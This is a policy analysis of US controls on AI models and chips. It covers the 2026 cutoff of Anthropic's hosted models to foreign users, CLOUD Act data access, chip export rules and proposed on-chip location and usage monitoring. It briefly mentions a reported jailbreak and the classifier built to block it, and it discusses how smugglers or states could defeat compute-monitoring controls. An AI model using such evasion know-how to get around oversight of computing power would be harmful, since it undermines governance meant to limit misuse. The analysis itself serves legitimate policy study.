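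On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

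The settlement also changed the product for foreign customers. Working closely with the US government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A bank in Milan that uses Fable 5 to check its software therefore got a somewhat different tool in July than in June, after negotiations in which neither the bank nor its regulator took part.

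The episode also put pressure on other developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with officials before release, and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow that path. Developers will probably treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory, and foreign customers would then have to wait for new models until American officials were satisfied with them.

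### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a customer in Lyon uses a model on Anthropic's servers, the servers receive a question and send back an answer, but the model's weights stay on the servers. BIS had held in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

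Rozenshtein separates three things the order might have controlled. The weights fit the law best, because they are technology that someone could copy and take abroad. But controlling them would affect foreign employees who have access to them, not ordinary users.

Another possibility is that the order controlled the model's answers. Export law covers information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some tools for attacking computers. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might count as an export, so a ban on those answers would be defensible. A ban on every answer, including harmless ones, makes sense only if the classifiers cannot reliably stop the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

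The broadest reading is that any use of the running model by a foreigner is an export. Anthropic's description of the order suggests this reading, which is the hardest to reconcile with the advisory opinions. Mayer Brown also objected that Lutnick's letter did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary, and that he applied one of the two provisions he cited to all foreigners, although it deals with military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. But the firm accepted that the models' reported hacking ability gave the fear of diversion some factual basis, and Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face.

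No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued to have it set aside, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. Legion's development team included Canadians working from Canada, and the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). A short cutoff can cause harm and end before a judge rules on whether it was lawful, leaving the next company that receives such a letter as unsure of its rights as Anthropic was.

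### What customers abroad lost

The immediate damage was small because few organisations had come to rely on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days (Key, 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). Key expected more gradual harm if such orders became common, because British companies that build on American models would always be a step behind American rivals.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models when an American order cut off its access. Officials justified the order by the danger of the models, but it stopped a close ally from examining that danger. The order also shut out Anthropic's own foreign researchers for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could keep out some of the people the company needed to fix the problem.

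Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, an 18-day interruption falls into a gap in many contracts because it is longer than the brief outages for which a supplier gives credits but may be too short to justify ending the agreement. Lutnick offered customers nothing in his letters, since he had dealt only with Anthropic.

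Allied governments mostly asked for better access. At the G7 summit that opened three days after the order, representatives of several countries suggested to Lutnick a scheme to let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. Euronews (2026) reported a similar position in Brussels, where officials accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to any that discriminated against trusted partners. Emerson might have called this trying to keep the supplier's goodwill while staying just as dependent on it. Seeking access was reasonable in the short term, because no ally could have built a replacement for Mythos 5 in those 18 days.

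The end of the order did not restore all access. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute to test, although American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* found no confirmed reason for the decision. OpenAI had let the institute test its newest model the week before.

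Companies can also withhold a service on their own initiative. SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet without an American order, because it ran the service and set the terms. A customer may not be able to tell whether the company or its government made the decision, which affects the remedies available because a contract can restrain the company but not its government.

### How a government obtains data

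A threat to cut off a service can also bring a government information, as Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity shows. More often, governments make legal demands for specific records. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant does not apply abroad, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they keep it.

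Under the CLOUD Act, investigators who want the contents of an account must still persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. They then serve the warrant on the provider, which finds the data and hands it over. The judge can also forbid the provider to tell the customer. American prosecutors could therefore obtain a European hospital's records without any European court knowing, although Justice Department guidance since 2017 has favoured asking an organisation directly before going to its cloud provider.

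The provider is usually the only party that can object in time. It can ask the US court to cancel the demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act. Chavez names only two such agreements in force, with the United Kingdom and Australia. A provider facing a conflict with German or Kenyan law must rely on the courts' general respect for foreign states, which is a less certain defence.

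Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately lets the government compel providers to help intelligence agencies monitor non-Americans abroad. A special court approves the categories of information that agencies may seek and the procedures they must follow, but it does not approve each target. The government then sends the provider a directive, which the provider can contest before the same court, but the target is not told about it. A 2024 amendment extended these directives to many service providers with access to equipment that stores or carries communications, a description that fits a data centre.

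Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 while Congress argued about renewing it. As of July, surveillance under existing approvals was due to continue into 2027. Even if those approvals also ended, American agencies could still tap networks abroad without a provider's help, under a 1981 executive order.

Nobody outside government knows how often these powers reach foreign customers' data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish transparency reports on the demands they receive, which show them contesting orders and narrowing their scope. Microsoft reported that in the second half of 2025 it handed over content belonging to a European business customer. But American law lets companies disclose national security demands only in broad numerical ranges and after a delay. Companies can include sealed court orders in their totals but cannot describe them. A low published figure is therefore only partly reassuring,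 and a hospital cannot use it to check whether its own records were handed over.

Hosted AI services increase the amount of data that foreign governments can demand. A radiologist who reads a scan alone leaves a short report in the hospital's files. If a hosted model reads it, the provider may also hold the image, the question and the answer. Safety measures can add to this data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could investigate jailbreaks. A law that requires a log of every AI result also adds to the data if a foreign provider keeps the log. Encryption limits what a government order can obtain, but a model ordinarily has to process the data unencrypted.

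Foreign governments have won some limits on US data collection. After *The New York Times* revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was collecting SWIFT payment records, European governments obtained oversight of each request and a means of redress. A 2022 US executive order requires signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, and created a review court for complaints from abroad. The EU's General Court upheld the resulting data-transfer arrangement in 2025, and an appeal is pending. But a later president could revoke the order, while the surveillance powers it restrains have a firmer basis in statute. Chavez adds that replacing the order with a law would not be enough unless the law also protected the people who judge the complaints from being fired.

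These remedies address the disclosure of data more than the loss of a service. European lawyers have spent more than a decade challenging American surveillance, and their work has produced an imperfect forum where Europeans can complain about it. A European customer that lost access to Fable 5 in June had no similar forum.

### How much computing power an American order could reach

Both powers depend on who operates a service, so a government that wants to know its exposure has to look at who runs its data centres as well as where they are. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure this for every country except the United States. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries, asking the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each and using ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. After checking the results by hand, they had a list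 of 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They recorded the operator of each project where they could identify one.

American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the investment value because they included many of the largest. The American share was higher among projects with reported AI uses.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
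|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues combined the 48% with an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's data centre capacity. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives about 76% of world capacity over which the US government might claim jurisdiction. Chinese companies were the only identified operators, by value, in 8 countries, and American companies in 26. Chinese operators abroad were mainly in Africa and South Asia, so a ministry in Zambia may have more reason to study Chinese disclosure law than the US CLOUD Act.

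The 76% figure is a rough guide. Its largest weakness is that it treats all unknown operators, who account for 36% of the value, as non-American. American companies have about 75% of the value among projects whose operator is known, and applying that share to the unknown operators would raise the total to about 88%. In the other direction, the sample probably understates Chinese capacity, because China publishes little about its data centres. Investment is also an imperfect proxy for computing power, since land, labour and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom, and some planned projects may never open.

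How much power a government gains from legal authority over an operator also depends on the service the operator provides. The study counts Equinix, which mainly rents out space and electricity for other companies' machines, as an operator alongside Amazon. A government could order Amazon to hand over a customer's files or close the customer's account. Equinix could cut off the power but would usually have no files to hand over.

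India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa look less exposed because each had more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. The US government could still affect them, since every AI project in the study that disclosed its processors was using American-designed chips.

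## Chips made abroad and the rules that travel with them

American-designed chips give the United States some control over data centres that no American company runs. But most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and one might go from TSMC to a server assembler in Malaysia and then to a data centre in India without entering the United States. To regulate such a chip, a state needs a basis for jurisdiction that follows the chip across borders. The United States bases its jurisdiction on the software and machines that foreign factories use.

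### The foreign direct product rule

American export law covers goods of American origin, goods leaving the United States and foreign goods with enough American content, usually 25%, or 10% for sanctioned countries. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, the law also covers some foreign goods that are the "direct product" of certain American technology or production equipment. This is known as the *foreign direct product rule*, and it has several versions for different goods and customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *foreign direct product rules analysis table* sorts these versions by the American input, the foreign product, and the destination or what the seller knows about the buyer.

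Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a processor for a company in Shanghai. The seller first has to check how the factory made it. American law applies if the chip is a direct product of listed American technology or software, which could include the program engineers used to lay out its circuits. It also applies if the plant, or a major component of the plant, is a direct product of such technology, so an American-designed etching machine can be enough. The chip need not contain any American parts or pass through the United States, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

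The seller then checks the chip against a list. The version of the rule written for AI covers processors above performance thresholds, based mainly on a score that combines how fast a chip calculates with the precision of the numbers it uses. A washing-machine controller made with the same tools would fall far below the thresholds.

The last step is to decide whether the sale needs a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats as a separate question in its *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. A powerful processor needs a licence to go to Shanghai but usually not to Lyon, though American law would still apply if the buyer in Lyon later resold it to China. Whoever ships or transfers the chip has to get the licence, and that could be the Taiwanese factory, the Malaysian assembler or a data centre selling old equipment. BIS kept this rule when it rewrote its chip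 controls in November 2026, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a covered chip stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a foreign server.

American officials cannot inspect a Taiwanese factory without Taiwan's consent, but the factory needs American machines, spare parts and software. In 2025 the US government told TSMC that a general permission to send American tools to its plant in Nanjing would end on 31 December. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't revokes TSMC's authorization to ship tools to its fabs* (2025) reported that each covered tool, part or chemical would then need its own approval, and that Washington had already withdrawn similar permissions from Samsung and SK Hynix. The decision showed how much a factory could lose, although it was not a punishment for breaking the rule.

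The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines in December 2024. BIS said in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that China was trying to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry, partly for military use. The extension covers many foreign machines that contain even one American chip, and BIS told exporters to presume that every chipmaking machine contains one. Mondaq concluded that it covers virtually every such machine in the world. However, exporters need a licence only for particular destinations or listed factories, and BIS exempted some companies based in allied countries.

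### Factories as inspectors

A *foundry*, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know what it is making. Its contract may forbid it to study the customer's design file, and another company may later package several pieces of silicon into one powerful processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also seen buyers use shell companies and understate what their chips could do. In January 2025 it therefore stopped accepting the customer's word and told foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, which is about ten years old, or on a more advanced one, is a controlled data-centre chip (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A foundry can apply this rule because it always knows which process it has used.

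A foundry can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is approved or authorised. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, most of them American. Others could count as *authorised* if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, had no parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and gave the foundry information about themselves. Every quarter the foundry has to tell BIS who these designers are, which chips they bought and how many. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), from the end of 2026 a designer will have to apply for approval to keep authorised status, and will then have it for only 180 days.

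The other way is to count transistors. A foundry that packages the chip itself outside the embargoed countries, or an approved packaging company, can certify that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The estimate is the number of transistors the process can fit per square millimetre, multiplied by the area of the silicon. At 100 million per square millimetre, a piece of 250 square millimetres has 25 billion transistors and passes. The count has to cover the whole package, so two such pieces packaged together have 50 billion and fail. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

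In November 2026 BIS withdrew the counting route for designers based or owned in China and many other countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also began to require a licence before a foundry or packaging company transfers a data-centre chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicted immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS had not already approved, because Israel is outside the partner groups. TSMC reportedly held back shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked whether they complied. The affected products included chips for phones and cars, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, which cited Nikkei Asia.

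Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so BIS can supervise many designers with little effort by requiring foundries to check them. The burden falls largely on companies abroad. A Singaporean start-up with a new phone processor may now need US approval before a Taiwanese factory will deliver it, although neither company is American and the phone is not a weapon.

### Conditions on sales to China

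In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain AI chips to China and Macau, and began judging each application separately. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips already on sale in the United States. Exporters must certify that their sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. For each product, China and Macau together may receive at most half as much computing power as has been shipped to American customers.

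Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips must not go to military users, and the exporter must describe how the buyer will prevent such users from accessing them remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS. American conditions would therefore apply to chips in a Chinese data centre and to the models trained there.

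BIS can enforce some of these conditions much better than others. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment on American soil, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go to China. While the chip is in the United States, BIS has ordinary territorial authority over it. (Shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.) After the chips arrive in China, BIS must rely largely on the buyer's records and promises.

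President Trump had also said that 25% would go to the United States under the new policy, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Few sales may now be taking place under these terms, because Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the company still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

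### What the American regime needs from abroad

The United States can impose rules on chip factories abroad, but its own AI industry depends on them. Taiwan allows TSMC to move production technology overseas only when it is at least two generations old, according to PC Gamer's *TSMC's latest tech won't come to its US fabs any time soon*. This export control will keep TSMC's Arizona plants behind those in Taiwan, however much Washington would like the newest technology. Taiwan's government also reviews the company's American investments. In June 2025 Taiwan moved closer to American policy by adding Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its own list of restricted customers.

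The machines in those factories come from several countries, including the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron. When BIS tightened its equipment rules in 2023, it appeared to be matching recent Dutch and Japanese limits, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The Netherlands widened its own controls in September 2024, so ASML needed permission from the Dutch government instead of the US government to export two of its older machines. It added measuring equipment to the controls in April 2025. An ally that adopts its own controls keeps the licensing decisions, even if it usually decides as the US government wanted.

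Congress may soon make that choice harder for allies. Eastland reports that the Match Act would set a period for negotiating with them, then direct the administration to impose American controls on their companies. An earlier draft would have barred ASML's staff from maintaining restricted machines already in China, but the current one allows it with American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the American policy would have a real cost for the Netherlands.

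Of these suppliers, China has the most leverage over minerals. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for chipmaking machines and many other products, and produces nearly all new gallium, a metal used in some chips. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. At the end of September, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses at least half owned by those companies. China replied in October with its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if their makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology.

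After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the American ownership rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and China suspended its October rules until 10 November 2026. China kept the licences it had introduced in April. The exchange is the clearest evidence that the American regime is vulnerable too, since the US government suspended a chip-control measure to protect the supply of minerals.

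China also has to be careful about whom its retaliation hurts. When it imposed a 125% tariff on American goods in April 2025, its customs service decided to treat a chip as coming from the place where a factory processed its silicon. This exempted American-designed chips made in Taiwan, which Chinese manufacturers needed, but not chips made in American plants. Tom's Hardware's *China's new semiconductor rule spares Taiwan fabs* adds that the decision suited Beijing's claim that Taiwan is part of China.

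### Controls inside the chip

A licence names a chip's destination, but the chip can be moved later. American prosecutors charged three people in November 2025 with smuggling chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, and three more in March 2026 over chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that, according to Senator Mike Rounds's office, reports had identified at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each. These figures come from officials who want stricter laws, and nobody knows the full scale.

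One remedy is a *location check*, in which a trusted server sends the chip a question that only it can answer, using a secret key stored inside, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot speed it up. The check fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in a device near the server, which is probably too hard for an ordinary reseller but may not be for a government laboratory. A chip with no network connection cannot reply, and an inspector would have to find out why there was no reply.

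Other controls concern how people use chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed controls on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research, and speculative. Five of them monitor how much computing takes place:

| Control | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now | Each company sees only its own customers, and privately owned chips are missing |
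| Software that recognises AI training from power and network patterns | Deployable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it on disguised work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can divide the work among companies |
| Electricity monitoring | Deployable now for finding large sites | Cannot by itself tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation |
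| Counting calculations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |

The software for recognising AI training reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model under cooperative conditions. This is little evidence of how well it would work on a developer who is trying to hide training.

Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that record calculations and data traffic, and adapting them would be the cheapest way to keep a usage log. But engineers designed them to find faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's internal software, so Ansari considers them weakest against someone who wants to cheat. They would suit domestic rules for cooperative cloud companies.

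A stronger design spreads thousands of small security blocks over the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, so the chip effectively has a licence that must be renewed. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but all of them are physically exposed. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors every instruction and all data entering and leaving the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect, but an attacker who breaks into it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the chip.

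Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker (commercial companies, well-funded groups and states) and argues that controls don't have to be unbreakable but should leave evidence of tampering, as the seals used by international nuclear inspectors do. This works only if somebody can examine the chip afterwards. A cloud company that has to let inspectors in would take a serious risk by opening the enclosure, but a state that has received smuggled chips has no reason to care whether the seal is broken.

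Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, that point would come between 2032 and 2034. The plan also assumes that a few companies will still make nearly all advanced chips by then, which Ansari warns may not be true. Proposals to verify AI treaties have the same timing problem, because the controls they would need most are the least mature.

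### The American bills on tracking

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that the committee's version did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off to their chips, and let the commerce secretary waive some requirements if they would hurt American competitiveness. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill as giving the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count as such a mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a smuggler could prepare for an inspection on a known date, and says nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice.

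The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the proposed on-chip controls "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the company did not respond to questions about his account. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies abroad whose main business is renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show processors' locations for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though software that a customer installs is easier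 to defeat than a key built into the chip.

In November, allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, had helped supply restricted chips to China added to the pressure (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the Chip Security Act, the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. None of the three is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Senate has passed a separate bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, but the House still has to vote on it.

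### Objections from the countries that buy the chips

An importing state's most serious objection is to chips that need renewed permission to work. Installed chips now protect a country against a cutoff because they keep running for years after shipments stop. If an American company had to renew each chip's licence every month, Washington could stop a foreign data centre within weeks by telling the company not to renew. That would give Washington nearly the same power over hardware in Nairobi as it had over Anthropic's hosted models in June. China's internet regulator raised the issue in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and remote shut-off functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had either function.

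A simple location check raises less of a privacy concern because it reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about the medical scans or bank records it is processing. Counting a chip's calculations reveals somewhat more, such as when a company is training a large model. A guard processor that sees all the data entering and leaving a chip is far more intrusive, and a hospital using one would have to trust both its maker and whichever government can give that maker orders. The American chip industry also objects that hasty mandates could undermine trust in American products abroad.

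Supporters reply that sellers can offer a chip to more countries if they can show where it is. Three makers of location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. They admitted that they would profit from the bill, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying a report by NBC. Their argument could still be right. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries it considers likely smuggling routes, unless the recipient is ultimately American and files monthly reports. A Malaysian operator that could prove its chips had never left the building would have a better case for a licence.

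The argument works for location checks, because the buyer gives up little information and may get chips it could not otherwise have. It does not work for a remote off switch, which would do little to prove that a chip is where it should be and would make the buyer more dependent on the seller's government. Importing states could accept location checks and refuse off switches, but neither the Chip Security Act's broad definition of a security mechanism nor Nvidia's software gives their regulators a say in which one they get.

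## Computing power rented in third countries

A location check can confirm that a chip is still in Malaysia, but it cannot show who is using it. An engineer in Shanghai can send data to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, train a model there and download the result without anyone moving a chip. *Remote access* means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, usually by renting them. For years it let Chinese companies use processors that American law stopped them from buying. The United States did not act against it until November 2026.

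### Why a ban on shipping chips did not clearly cover renting them

American export law applies to goods, software and technology, which a company exports by shipping or transmitting them. A cloud company that rents out a chip keeps the chip and sends customers only the results of their calculations. For this reason, BIS, the bureau that administers these controls, used to advise that "the service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its regulations, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by the American law firm WilmerHale. Similar advice made it hard to explain in June 2026 how using a hosted Anthropic model could be an export.

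BIS imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) said the controls were meant to limit the development and production in China of certain semiconductors and the equipment for making them. Whether a finished chip needed a licence depended mainly on its destination. A powerful processor needed one to go to Shanghai but usually not to Singapore, even if the buyer there was a subsidiary of a company in Shanghai.

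In October 2023 BIS added a headquarters test, which required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they were "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary could no longer buy the chips without a licence. But a Singaporean company could buy them and rent them to the subsidiary, and BIS did not say whether those chips were also "for" the Chinese company. A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, though none of them has a very large economy.

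The Biden administration tried a much wider approach in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for large chip sales to most of them. It also controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, which would have limited what a foreign data centre could train for a Chinese customer. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the replacement took 18 months.

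According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, BIS could have acted sooner because it can attach conditions about cloud customers to the licences it grants for chips. It had not done so in the past, probably because officials did not think remote access was an urgent threat. It also could not have done so for most sales to Malaysia or Singapore, because they did not need a licence.

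### How much computing power China rents

In the best-known case, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers copied their training data onto the servers and planned to take the finished model home. A server of this kind usually holds eight chips, so the company may have rented about 2,400 chips.

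INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a company in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* describes a deal between ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and a Malaysian cloud company. According to Wccftech, the Chinese internet company Tencent reportedly rented computing power from Datasection, whose chips are mainly in Japan and Australia. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mostly on rented chips in South-East Asia.

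The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that China will have computing power equal to 4.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026, including about 1 million (about 22%) rented from foreign clouds. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, relayed the forecast from a report in the South China Morning Post. For the end of 2027, the institute forecast a total of 8.8 million, including 2.8 million (32%) rented. Rentals would therefore provide 1.8 million of the 4.2 million added in a year, or more than two-fifths of the growth.

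The institute considered four sources: chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The cloud figure is probably among the least reliable. Researchers can estimate production and legal imports from factory output and sales, but rental contracts are private and involve no shipments across the Chinese border. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China made and acquired in 2025, but not of how much computing power its companies rent. The forecast for 2027 may also be too high, since the institute was still urging Washington to restrict such rentals when it made the forecast.

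ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers a partial check. It counts the chips China has obtained by every route, and it also works backwards from the computing power needed to train and run Chinese models. The second method could detect rented power that nobody had counted, because it covers the power a model uses wherever the chips are, but it could not show which country the chips were in.

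Leakage is the percentage of the reduction achieved by the controls that rentals offset, so it can differ from the 22% rented share. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. By the institute's figures, they have 3.6 million H100 equivalents from sources other than foreign clouds and rent another 1 million. If they would have had 10 million without the controls, the controls cut that by 6.4 million and rentals offset 16% of the cut. If they would have had 6 million, the cut is 2.4 million and leakage is 42%. Both percentages are too high if some of these companies would have rented abroad anyway, for example to serve customers there.

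Renting may also matter less to Chinese developers than the totals suggest. The institute estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributed much of this to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation still requires chips, but it would give developers another way to keep up if they could no longer rent computing power.

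### The remote access rule

BIS released its rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop anyone from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Its announcement described the rule, unusually, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just accused the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, of acting too slowly against the data centre company Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

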